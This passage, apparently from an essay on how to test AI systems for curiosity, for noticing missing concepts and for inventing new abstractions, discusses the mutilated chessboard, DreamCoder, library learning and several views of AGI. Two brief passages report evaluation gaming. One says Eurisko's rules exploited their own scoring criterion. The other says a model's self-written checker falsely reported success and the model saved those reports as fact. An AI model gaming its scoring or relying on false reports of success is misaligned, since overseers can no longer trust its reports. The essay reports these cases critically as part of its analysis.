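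Amayuelas and colleagues require a curious agent to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for what it will learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its context, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The goal has to be better prediction and not just surprise, because an agent that sought surprise might watch static on a television forever, since it could never learn to predict it.

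They conclude that current language-model agents are not curious and merely sample from a fixed distribution. Fixed parameters can't establish this, because a fixed program can learn if it stores what it finds. One of their own examples, WorldLLM, meets all four requirements by revising hypotheses written in ordinary language. Astra, too, wrote a program to predict the patrols in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though nobody knows whether it chose any of its moves to gain information.

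Amayuelas and colleagues accept that when the relevant process may be hidden inside a model, researchers should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model lacks it. They suggest tests that could settle this. In one, an agent chooses among several actions that are about equally useful for its task, and researchers check whether it prefers the most informative one.

For open-ended research they add a fifth requirement, that the agent choose for itself what to investigate. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, people choose the problem and set the standard of success. They therefore supply part of the frame, meaning the concepts, permitted moves and standard of success within which someone poses a problem. An agent might be very curious within its frame and never notice that the frame is wrong.

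### Noticing that a concept is missing

This is the hardest kind of ignorance to test for, because asking about the missing concept reveals it. If someone asks the baker whether the ratio of water to flour explains her doughs, she only has to check. Asking whether her lists of weights leave anything out is vaguer, but it still suggests that they do, and a model could learn to always answer yes.

The baker may also be unable to tell from her confidence that she is missing the right rule. Suppose she has thought of only two rules, that a dough is slack if it contains more than 600 grams of water and that it is slack if it weighs more than 1,200 grams. She considers them equally likely, but expects the water rule to fail 10% of the time and the weight rule 20%. She then makes a slack dough with 400 grams of water and 500 of flour, and a firm one with 700 and 1,000. Both rules are wrong about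 both doughs, but by Bayes' theorem the odds are now 0.2 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.1, or four to one, in favour of the weight rule. She becomes 80% confident in it because her probabilities must add up to 100% across the rules she has thought of.

Even the favoured rule gave these two results a probability of only 4%, which is a warning sign. But she could blame a faulty scale or a bad sack of flour, and sometimes she would be right.

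*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can create and improve explanations without limit. The proposal draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. Such a system has to find and correct its errors. Thomas treats "unreachable" errors, where the system's current hypotheses can't express what is wrong, as central to general intelligence.

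For example, a system may learn from years of weather records that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. If its hypotheses contain only correlations, they can't express whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm, and more records of the same kind won't help. The system needs a new kind of hypothesis, about what happens when someone intervenes.

Thomas therefore asks three questions about any proposed general intelligence. How do its errors change as it acts and learns? Which errors can its current hypotheses not reach? How does it produce and test new hypotheses that can reach those errors?

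Thomas believes that language models fail here because their set of possible hypotheses is fixed, like a pocket calculator's. A model's architecture, vocabulary and context length determine which functions it could ever compute, and training only selects among them.

This argument is too weak, because the set is so large that it may well include models that describe new concepts in words or write programs that use them. A brain's anatomy also limits what it can compute, but people still form new concepts. The baker, for instance, could always divide one weight by another, but she was stuck because the ratio was not among the rules she was considering. Thomas also accepts that adding an external memory enlarges the set, and many agents already have one in the form of files. The limits of a system's architecture don't settle whether it can get beyond the hypotheses it is currently considering,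 so this has to be tested by experiment.

Thomas's account of conversations with chatbots is more useful to testers. When a chatbot seems to have had an insight, the user may have chosen the questions, spotted the mistakes, brought in outside facts and kept only the best transcript. Testers who want to know whether a system can notice an inadequate concept therefore have to make sure that the system noticed it, rather than the user.

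Testers could give a system a series of research tasks, supplying adequate concepts for half of them and inadequate concepts for the rest. They would not hint at any problem, and would record when the system objected to the concepts. The tasks with adequate concepts would reveal whether it always objects. Even then, the testers would have to know the missing concepts themselves, and a model trained on much of the internet might have read about them. Thomas thinks no test of general intelligence can be definitive, and recommends using several.

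### How people compare

People have all these weaknesses too. Xu compares models' errors with false memories that many people share, and with the old belief that the earth is the centre of the universe. If most people are badly calibrated and seldom question their concepts, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

Psychological experiments support much of this objection. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people who answered general-knowledge questions were often wrong even when they said they were certain. In 2013 Trafton Drew and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. Twenty of them didn't notice the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of a typical nodule and eye-tracking showed that most of the twenty had looked straight at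 it. An agent that lists a file called solution.sh and carries on is behaving in a similar way.

People also persist with a method that has stopped working. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out amounts of water using three jars. They practised on problems they could solve by filling the second jar, then pouring from it once into the first jar and twice into the third. Later he gave them jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, and many people failed to find 28 − 3 = 25, which is easy to see without the practice. A reminder not to be blind helped some people find simpler solutions, much as the message to reflect helped gpt-oss-120b.

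But people can do better in good conditions. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, are well calibrated about rain. In the experiment on news sources that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people were also more willing than the models to withhold judgement.

Failing to recognise its own ignorance can't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because most people would sometimes fail the same test. A fair comparison would count how often people and machines succeed under the same conditions. Engländer and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show that agents notice less than people would.

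Data on whether people notice that they lack a concept are scarcer still. Luchins's subjects overlooked a subtraction they already knew how to do, a mistake that is easier to correct than the lack of a concept. The clearest cases of people realising that they needed a new concept come from the history of science, where the realisation sometimes took generations. If an AI system realised this unprompted even a few times, that would be strong evidence of the ability, but a hundred failures would show only that it was no better than most people.

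## What counts as building a new abstraction

Someone who notices that a concept is missing still has to come up with it. A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows what this involves. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

### The mutilated chessboard

One way to find out is to try every arrangement. There are over 12 million ways to cover a full board, according to Roitblat, so this is impractical for a person but not for a computer. The computer's answer would apply only to that board, and it would have to start again for a ten-by-ten board, which has about 259 billion coverings when it is whole.

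The other way is to look at the colours. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so it always covers one black square and one white one. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If the two removed corners were white, the cut board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones, so every arrangement of dominoes leaves at least two black squares uncovered.

The same argument applies to every board with an even number of squares along each side, and to the removal of any two squares of the same colour. If the two missing squares have different colours, dominoes can always cover the rest, so the colours of two missing squares determine whether the board can be covered. With four missing squares, knowing the colours is not always enough. If we remove both neighbours of a corner square and two other squares of the corner's colour, equal numbers of each colour remain, but no domino can cover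 the corner.

Psychologists call this an insight problem. *Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) contrasts such problems with "move problems", which psychologists have defined formally and studied at length. Roitblat explains that in an insight problem the solver can't tell whether a step has helped. Someone who has placed 29 dominoes on the cut board is no nearer to an answer than someone who has placed ten. He quotes the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who compare solving such a problem to groping around a huge dark room for a diamond and eventually deciding to look for the light switch instead.

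### Cao and Yang's definition

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, try to say exactly when a new concept is worth having. They start from the idea that a good concept shortens descriptions. "Number", for instance, applies to any collection of objects, so people don't need separate ideas for five apples and five chairs. Cao and Yang call a concept "generative" if it meets two conditions.

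The saving condition is that the concept must repay its own length across a family of tasks:

length of the concept + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it.

The reach condition is that the new concept must make at least some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. Cao and Yang assume that the solver can do only a limited amount of searching, and they count the shortest solution it can find within that limit. A task is unsolvable if the solver can find no solution within the limit.

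Suppose a family has 20 tasks, and each solution takes 50 bits to write down, or 1,000 bits in all. Adding a concept that takes 120 bits to define shortens each solution to 30 bits, so the total falls to 120 + 20 × 30 = 720 bits. For a single task, the concept would raise the total from 50 bits to 120 + 30 = 150 bits. The concept saves 20 bits per task, so the total stays the same with six tasks and falls with seven or more.

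### A flaw in the definition

The two conditions interfere with each other. Cao and Yang treat a task that the solver can't solve within its budget as having an infinitely long solution. If a concept makes even one such task solvable, the total length without the concept was infinite. If every task is solvable with the concept, the new total is finite, so the concept automatically meets the saving condition, even if it is a million bits long and shortens no other solution.

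If any task remains out of reach, both totals are infinite. Neither is less than the other, so the concept fails however useful it is. Mathematics always has unsolved problems, so no concept would qualify for a family of tasks that included one.

A simple repair is to add up the bits only for tasks that the solver can solve both with and without the concept, and use the reach condition for the rest. Suppose 15 of the 20 tasks were solvable from the start, three become solvable with the concept and two remain unsolved. The 15 tasks took 750 bits before and take 120 + 15 × 30 = 570 bits now. The concept therefore meets both conditions, while the million-bit concept no longer meets both.

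The repaired definition is a little too strict for concepts that mostly make new tasks solvable. If only five tasks had been solvable before, the total would rise from 250 bits to 270, and the concept would not meet the definition even if it made a hundred other tasks solvable. We could instead add a fixed number of bits to the total for each unsolved task, but then whether a concept met the definition would depend on the number we chose.

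The repaired sum also ignores tasks that the solver can no longer solve once it has a new concept, which can happen because the concept adds an option to try at every step. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, estimate that the difficulty of a search is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten options, a six-step solution is one of a million candidates. If an eleventh option shortens this solution to four steps, there are only 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates. But a six-step solution that doesn't use the new option is now one of 11⁶, or about 1.77 million. If the solver can check only 1.5 million, it has lost that task. A full definition should therefore subtract the tasks lost from the tasks gained.

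Whether a concept counts as a new abstraction also depends on how much computation is available. A fast computer can solve the eight-by-eight board by plain search, so the colouring idea lets it solve new cases only on larger boards.

### Names, shorthand, recombinations and inherited concepts

Naming something is not the same as building an abstraction. Calling the cut board "Stumpy" makes it easier to talk about, but doesn't make the puzzle any easier. Nor does an abstraction need a new name, since Cao and Yang point out that it can be a new, stable meaning for an existing word.

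A local shorthand helps with only one problem. Someone trying arrangements on the cut board might notice that a certain cluster of dominoes always leaves a hole, and write "bad corner" whenever it comes up. This saves effort on that board, but perhaps on no other. The compact notation Astra used in the ARC-AGI-3 games could be this kind of shorthand or something more general.

New combinations of familiar ideas are harder to classify. People who hear the chessboard puzzle already know about colours and counting, and the baker's hydration is only one weight divided by another. Cao and Yang rank combining below inventing, because the parts have to exist before anyone can combine them.

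Research on automated proofs suggests that this distinction is not so sharp. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) states that in a basic proof system called resolution, any proof that dominoes can't cover the cut board must grow exponentially with the size of the board, at least when the puzzle is written in the usual way. In 1966 Grigori Tseitin proposed letting a proof introduce new variables, each shorthand for a formula made of earlier ones. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains that with this addition, some problems that need exponentially long proofs in resolution have proofs of polynomial size. The chessboard is one of these problems. Reusable lemmas shorten its proofs further, by a factor of more than nine on a 1,000 by 1,000 board.

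Each of these new variables is a recombination of old parts, yet together they make huge boards tractable. A concept made entirely of old parts can therefore be a real abstraction, as long as the solver keeps the combination as a unit and it helps with many problems. The short proofs work through the board column by column and use remainders after division by three, so the colouring idea isn't the only concept that makes the puzzle tractable.

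Neither condition in the definition concerns where a concept came from, so a concept the solver has only read about also qualifies. Cao and Yang say that today's models get their concepts this way, from training data. They ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics would form the concept of number, and keep it for later, if it were shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They write that no current system does this. The leading models can't be used to test whether they could, because all of them were trained on text about numbers.

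### Boden's distinctions

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory from transformational creativity. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an existing space of possibilities, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of her examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists pictured such molecules as open chains.

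The kind of creativity a step shows depends on which possibilities the thinker was already considering. Counting colours transforms the problem for someone who has only thought about placing dominoes, but it is just another technique to try for a mathematician who has used colouring arguments before. Testers therefore can't classify a system's idea without knowing what possibilities it was already considering.

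Boden also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new to humanity. A child who works out the colouring argument alone has built an abstraction, even though mathematicians have known it for decades. A test of the ability only requires the idea to be new to the person, though it is hard to establish that an idea is new to a language model. Testers can avoid this difficulty by requiring concepts new to humanity, but hardly any people ever produce one.

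### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang think AI has two gaps. One is the vocabulary gap, which is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for reuse, instead of recombining those that people have supplied. Keeping them matters because an idea that exists only in a model's context is lost when the session ends.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging which new concepts are worth keeping. A verifier is whatever decides whether a proposed answer or concept is good, such as a proof checker or an experiment. Some verifiers are just slow, such as a drug trial that may take years but has criteria for success that are known in advance. Cao and Yang are more concerned with concepts whose value lies partly in problems that nobody can state without those concepts.

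Negative numbers are a good example of a new abstraction. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi treated x² + bx = c, x² + c = bx and x² = bx + c as three types of equation, each with its own method, because he used only positive numbers. With negative numbers, all three are cases of x² + px + q = 0. A mathematician of the time could have worked out that simplification. But nobody could have assessed how useful negative numbers would be for graphs with points to the left of zero, or for the theory of electric charge, because neither existed yet. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta had given rules for calculating with negative numbers in the seventh century, and some European mathematicians still rejected them in the eighteenth.

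One response is to let a system revise its own standards as its concepts change. Cao and Yang favour this but warn that the system could cheat. Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing. Some of its rules got higher scores by exploiting the criterion used to score them.

People seem able to judge, at least on a small scale, how useful a concept will be later. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of geometric patterns from a few simple shapes and operations. Participants could save a piece at any point as a "helper" for later patterns.

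For half of the participants, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so saving whatever had been useful before worked well. The other half got groups of four patterns that shared a hidden piece. Suppose the first pattern in a group has eight parts, and five of them form the shared piece. If we score a helper by its size times the number of solutions that contain it, the whole first pattern scores 8 and the piece scores 5. After all four patterns, the first pattern still scores 8, but the piece scores 20. A learner that looks only at past solutions would therefore start by saving the whole first pattern instead of the more useful shared piece.

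In these groups, people's most frequently saved helpers shortened the whole series more than those chosen by a program that looked only at past patterns. They also did better than helpers written by GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people anticipate future tasks, but they didn't build a model that does so, and people may simply be good at spotting pieces that look useful. The experiment is also an easy case of the verifier gap, because the standard of success never changed.

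### How DreamCoder builds concepts

DreamCoder is a program that builds its own concepts in a limited setting. It learns to write short programs from examples of what they should do, by repeating a three-phase cycle.

1. It searches for programs that solve its tasks, using the functions in its library.
2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms to find code that they share, and adds the shared pieces that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions.
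3. It trains a neural network, on its past solutions and on problems it makes up, to guess which functions a new task will need.

The second phase applies a condition very close to Cao and Yang's saving condition. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list looks different at first from one that subtracts one from every number, but after rewriting, they share a function that applies some operation to each item. The neural network in the third phase counteracts the drawback of a larger library by steering the search away from unlikely options.

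The functions build on one another. From about a hundred list problems, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, and then to find its nth largest number. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This solution makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program makes 32 calls when written in the original vocabulary. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

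The library also helped with new problems. With ten minutes per task, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing tasks from a programming competition before it had learned anything and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with basic arithmetic and list operations and found 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. In the process, it built parts of vector algebra and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force.

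DreamCoder had no physics textbook to learn from, so these concepts were new to it, though not to humanity. It meets the definition more clearly than any language model could, because we know what it started with. But people chose the tasks and supplied the examples used to check its answers. The inverse-square law was worth building partly because the researchers had included several laws with that form. Cao and Yang accept that DreamCoder partly closes the vocabulary gap within formal programming languages, but they think it does nothing to close the verifier gap.

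### Do language models reuse what they store?

Language models can write programs for much messier problems, so researchers have had them build libraries too. In several cases, the models hardly used the libraries. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that stores lemmas (small proved results) to help with later proofs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. A second system, TroVE, stored functions for solving mathematical word problems, but it successfully reused a stored function only three times in 3,201 questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have been too varied to allow much reuse.

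Both systems had nevertheless reported higher accuracy than methods without a library. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) explains how that could happen. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and a simpler method solved 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing power. When both methods were given the same computing power, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%, which is no real difference.

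Newer models reuse much more. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control robots and save useful routines for later tasks. On the first half of the hardest set of simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different routines a total of 660 times. One routine, which it had written to grip a bowl by the rim because the bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, appeared in 66 later programs. About half of Claude's programs for these tasks used routines it had written for a different simulator, compared with two fifths of Kimi-k3's and almost none of the other three models'.

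Counting how often agents reuse sub-skills doesn't show that reuse helps. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79% to 86% of their sub-skills from a library, but the paper notes that this measures retrieval and not the value of what they retrieved. Wang and colleagues have better evidence, because they gave the same model different libraries and found that the contents made a clear difference. GPT-5.6-sol completed 46.9% of the hardest tasks without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with the one Opus wrote.

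This is good evidence that some models can store routines that are useful across many tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the models invented those routines, since people have long picked up bowls by the rim and the models' training data probably describes it.

The models were also bad at judging what to keep. In one experiment without an outside judge, Opus wrote its own program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The checker later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Opus had saved the checker's result in its memory as a fact, and every later session in that run relied on it. The run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up but without that checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

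## The argument for judging AGI by new abstractions

In the early eighteenth century, people who studied heat generally assumed that a thermometer showed how much heat an object contained. This assumption works well enough for liquid water. A kilogram at 80°C mixed with a kilogram at 0°C gives two kilograms at 40°C. But if the second kilogram is ice at 0°C, the result is two kilograms of water at about 0°C, and a lot of heat seems to have disappeared.

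Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained this by treating heat and temperature as different quantities. A melting solid absorbs heat without getting warmer, and Black called this heat latent. He pointed out that if ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt, every spring thaw would cause a terrible flood.

Suppose somebody in 1750 had made a benchmark with a thousand questions asking for the final temperature when hot and cold water are mixed, and any answer within one degree counted as correct. A solver could get a perfect score by averaging the starting temperatures, weighted by mass, and would never need Black's distinction.

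### The premises

The argument for judging AGI by new abstractions applies the same reasoning to benchmarks in general:

1. General intelligence covers the kinds of problem that humans have solved.
2. Humans solved some of these problems only after somebody saw that the existing concepts were inadequate and made new ones.
3. A benchmark supplies the concepts, the form of the answer and the rule for scoring it.
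4. A score therefore measures how well a system searches within a frame that somebody else has built.
5. A system can be good at searching within a frame but unable to see that the frame is inadequate or to build a better one.

Therefore, benchmark scores cannot establish that a system is generally intelligent.

The first two premises imply that a generally intelligent system must be able to replace a frame, and the other three imply that a system could get perfect scores without that ability.

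### Deutsch, Misra, Zahavy and Bennett

Several researchers defend something like this argument, but they disagree about what current systems lack.

David Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and says that this is the property to look for in AGI. He also thinks that general intelligences choose their own problems. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he believes that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. A system that built new concepts only on request would therefore still lack something he considers essential.

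Yet Deutsch has accepted one proposed test. Sam Altman asked him whether a future model would be an AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, a theory physicists have long sought, and could explain how it had done so. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The two positions are compatible if people can recognise general intelligence from an achievement and the reasoning behind it, but can't write a test for it in advance.

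Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, uses geometry to describe what current models lack. On The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), he imagined a table with a row for every possible prompt, giving the probability of each possible next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or parts of words, and prompts 8,000 items long, the number of rows would have more than 37,000 digits. A model can only learn a compressed version of this table, which Misra pictures as a manifold, a smooth surface inside a much larger space. He thinks that a model answers new prompts by moving around on this surface. In the podcast episode *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), he said that current models "navigate, they do not create". His contrasting example is Albert Einstein, who made a new manifold when he replaced Newton's physics.

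Misra's experiments support part of this account. He and his colleagues trained small neural networks on tasks with too many possible cases to memorise. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the ideal probabilities for each task, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, came within a thousandth of a bit of the ideal. But Bayes' rule only redistributes confidence among the hypotheses a learner already has, which is how the baker became 80% confident in a wrong rule about dough. The experiments don't show which hypotheses are missing from a large model trained on much of the internet.

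In *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, Misra (2026) uses the digits of pi to explain what he thinks training leaves out. Someone who knows only that each digit occurs about equally often needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to record each one, so a million digits take about 3.32 million bits. A program that computes all of them takes a few lines. Misra argues that deep learning learns the outputs but not the program that produces them.

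The usual training method doesn't make this inevitable, however. It penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability the model gave to what came next. On the digits of pi, the penalty would be about 3.32 bits per digit for a model that had learned only the digit frequencies, and zero for one that had learned to compute pi. The penalty therefore favours a program that computes pi, though training may fail to find it.

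Misra's version is also hard to test. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that a language model had helped him with a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Asked whether this was a sign of generality, Misra said it confirmed his view. He argued that the relevant mathematics was already on the model's manifold, and that Knuth supplied the new part when he put together a proof. But if nobody can say beforehand where the manifold ends, one can explain any success by saying the manifold was larger than expected. Misra does offer one test that avoids this problem, which is to train a model only on physics from before general relativity and see whether it finds the theory.

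In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that language models lack one of the three types of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished, which are deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction means applying a known rule to a case, such as using Black's theory to predict the temperature of a mixture. Induction means getting a rule from many cases, such as the averaging rule for water. Abduction means inventing an explanation for a surprising result, as Black did. Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science requires. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can choose the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing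 a disease. The harder kind of abduction requires inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's main example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which led him to the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Newton's theory had hardly any known errors at the time, the main one being a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Zahavy uses this against Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that discovery is a form of data compression. One could reply that Einstein compressed two laws, of gravity and of inertia, into one. Zahavy answers that the simplicity came only at the end, and that a system looking for short descriptions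 might have added a planet instead.

But a system can detect a problem without making prediction errors. Zahavy himself thinks a model could have detected the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the new theories of electromagnetic fields. He also thinks a model could plausibly have derived general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The remaining step is inventing those assumptions, which he attributes to Einstein's ability to imagine physical sensations. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

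The case for this is weak. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but other people may invent concepts differently. Zahavy accepts that the leap may not depend on the physical world in mathematics. He also says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, though not physical imagination. Models have since solved nearly all of those puzzles, so if he is right, they can probably make some leaps of this kind.

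Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some the other can't. By this rule, a system that could prove theorems no human can, but could not do some experiment a human scientist can, would be neither more nor less adaptable than the scientist.

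Bennett's definition includes building new concepts only because scientists sometimes have to do it. He also expects that making models larger would eventually work, but he objects that current methods need far too much data and energy.

A robot that learned from physical experience and formed new concepts whenever its instructions required them would have the grounding that Zahavy wants. Deutsch could still object that the robot had never chosen its own problem. That requirement may be too strict even for people, since many scientists do good work on problems their employers assign. Einstein began work on gravity while writing a review article that an editor had commissioned, although nobody had asked him to go as far as he did.

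### Most people never create a concept new to humanity

Humanity has solved the problems that the first premise mentions, but few individuals have solved one that required a new concept. If an AI has to do what Black and Einstein did to count as generally intelligent, nearly everybody lacks general intelligence by the same standard.

Deutsch has faced a version of this objection because he holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing, and whether Deutsch's view of people would be wrong if they couldn't.

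A defender of the argument can say that capacity matters, not achievement. With enough education, time and interest, someone who can't add up a deposit slip today might do far more. This may be true, but it is almost impossible to check, and an AI company could say the same about its model.

It is better to lower the requirement. Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas new to the thinker from ideas new to humanity, and almost everyone forms concepts of the first kind. A new parent, for example, may work out that the baby has one cry for hunger and another for tiredness, and then use the distinction every night. If general intelligence requires only forming concepts that are new to the thinker, the objection fails.

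But if a concept need only be new to the thinker, a model's failure to discover something like relativity no longer shows that it lacks general intelligence. Defenders of the argument can't apply the lower standard to people and the higher one to machines.

### Human novelty as recombination, and as teamwork

Perhaps people never make entirely new concepts either. Black's theory combined temperature, mass and an extra quantity for melting, and people already commonly mixed things and measured them. Einstein's theory of gravity used a mathematics of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in the nineteenth century. If great scientists only recombined existing ideas, a machine that does the same isn't missing anything.

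*Inside the Language Machine*, a blog post, replies that real breakthroughs "aren't combinations: they're new coordinate systems". This is a bad reply because mathematicians usually define new coordinates by combining old ones. If x and y give a point's position on a map, we can define its distance from the centre as r = √(x² + y²). The equation of a circle of radius 5 around the centre then changes from x² + y² = 25 to r = 5. Everything in the new description came from the old one, but it makes some problems much easier.

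The better reply is that, as with the chessboard proofs, a concept made of old parts can still be a real abstraction if it makes further problems solvable, and Black's concept did. The second premise still holds, since it doesn't require anyone to create a concept from nothing. But critics then can't just say that language models only recombine what they have read. They have to show that the models' combinations don't make further problems solvable.

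A related objection is that concepts come from communities. Black relied on reliable thermometers and on earlier experiments with mixtures. Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with curvature. In 1912 and 1913 they found nearly the right equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein didn't find the correct ones until November 1915, and by then he knew the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem.

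Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that even one person's intelligence depends on institutions, incentives and knowledge passed on by others. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who regards the "collective brain", rather than the individual mind, as the unit of adaptive intelligence. If so, comparing a single model with a lone genius is a mistake, and comparing a group of AI agents with a research community would be fairer.

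But a community gets a new concept only if some members propose it and others recognise that it is worth having. Individuals do both, so testers can still ask whether a model could do either. Deciding who deserves the credit is hard, as with Knuth and the language model. Testers would need a full record of who noticed the problem, who proposed each idea and who decided which ones to keep.

### Tests that hide the frame

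A benchmark can require concepts that it doesn't supply. Suppose the designers of the 1750 benchmark had secretly included some questions about mixing ice and water. A solver who averaged the temperatures of a kilogram of ice at 0°C and a kilogram of water at 80°C would predict a final temperature of 40°C, find that it was actually near 0°C, and have to rethink.

That alone doesn't require Black's concept, because a solver might just add an exception for ice, subtracting 80 for each kilogram of it before dividing by the total mass. For two kilograms of water at 80°C and one kilogram of ice, this gives (2 × 80 − 80) ÷ 3, or about 27°C, which is right. The designers would need a further question, such as what happens when water freezes. If melting takes in heat, freezing should give it back. That is why a tub of water in a cellar helps protect vegetables from frost. This question would separate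 a solver who has built Black's concept from one who has only added the exception, because the exception doesn't cover freezing.

ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules and goals in a similar way, so the third premise is not true of every benchmark, at least not completely.

A test with a hidden frame cannot check for concepts new to humanity, because somebody must already have the frame to score the answers. That limit does not apply to concepts new to the solver. A child who learns the concept of number has achieved something real, even though adults already understand it.

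A more serious difficulty is that a model may already have the concept that a test's designers think they have hidden from it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that language models have a fixed stock of abstractions, but that it is large enough to cover nearly everything people know. Its example is a model that learns from a prompt that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and then correctly adds 3 to it. The model already has the idea of a variable, so it only has to fit the new word into a template. In the same way, a model might solve an unfamiliar game with a template for games. The essay concludes that it is very hard to tell from outside whether such a system is generally intelligent.

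Designers could invent worlds with laws found in no textbook, but those worlds would have to make sense, and a world that makes sense will usually resemble something people have written about.

Even a test that hides all its concepts gives the solver a task. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that a generally intelligent agent must be able to generate new tasks for itself, and that any fixed number of tasks would be an arbitrary threshold for AGI. Testers could leave an agent in a laboratory and watch what it decides to study, but they would have no answer key to score it against.

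### Changing the frame as a larger search

The fourth premise assumes a difference between searching within a frame and changing it. But one can also describe changing the frame as a search through a space of frames. In a forum discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*, one commenter insists that creativity must use some form of search because there is no other way to find new solutions. Bennett also writes that one can in theory describe any problem as a search problem.

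This seems right in principle. If someone can write a concept as a computer program, a machine that tries every program in order of length will eventually reach it. We need not suppose that people have some mysterious ability other than search. Deutsch's own account, in which people guess at explanations and then criticise them, is compatible with this.

Checking every possible string of 120 bits would take too long. There are 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, of them, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. Saying that Black searched a larger space therefore leaves out how he found the right place to look, which is the interesting part. A search also needs a way to recognise success, and a new frame can change what counts as success.

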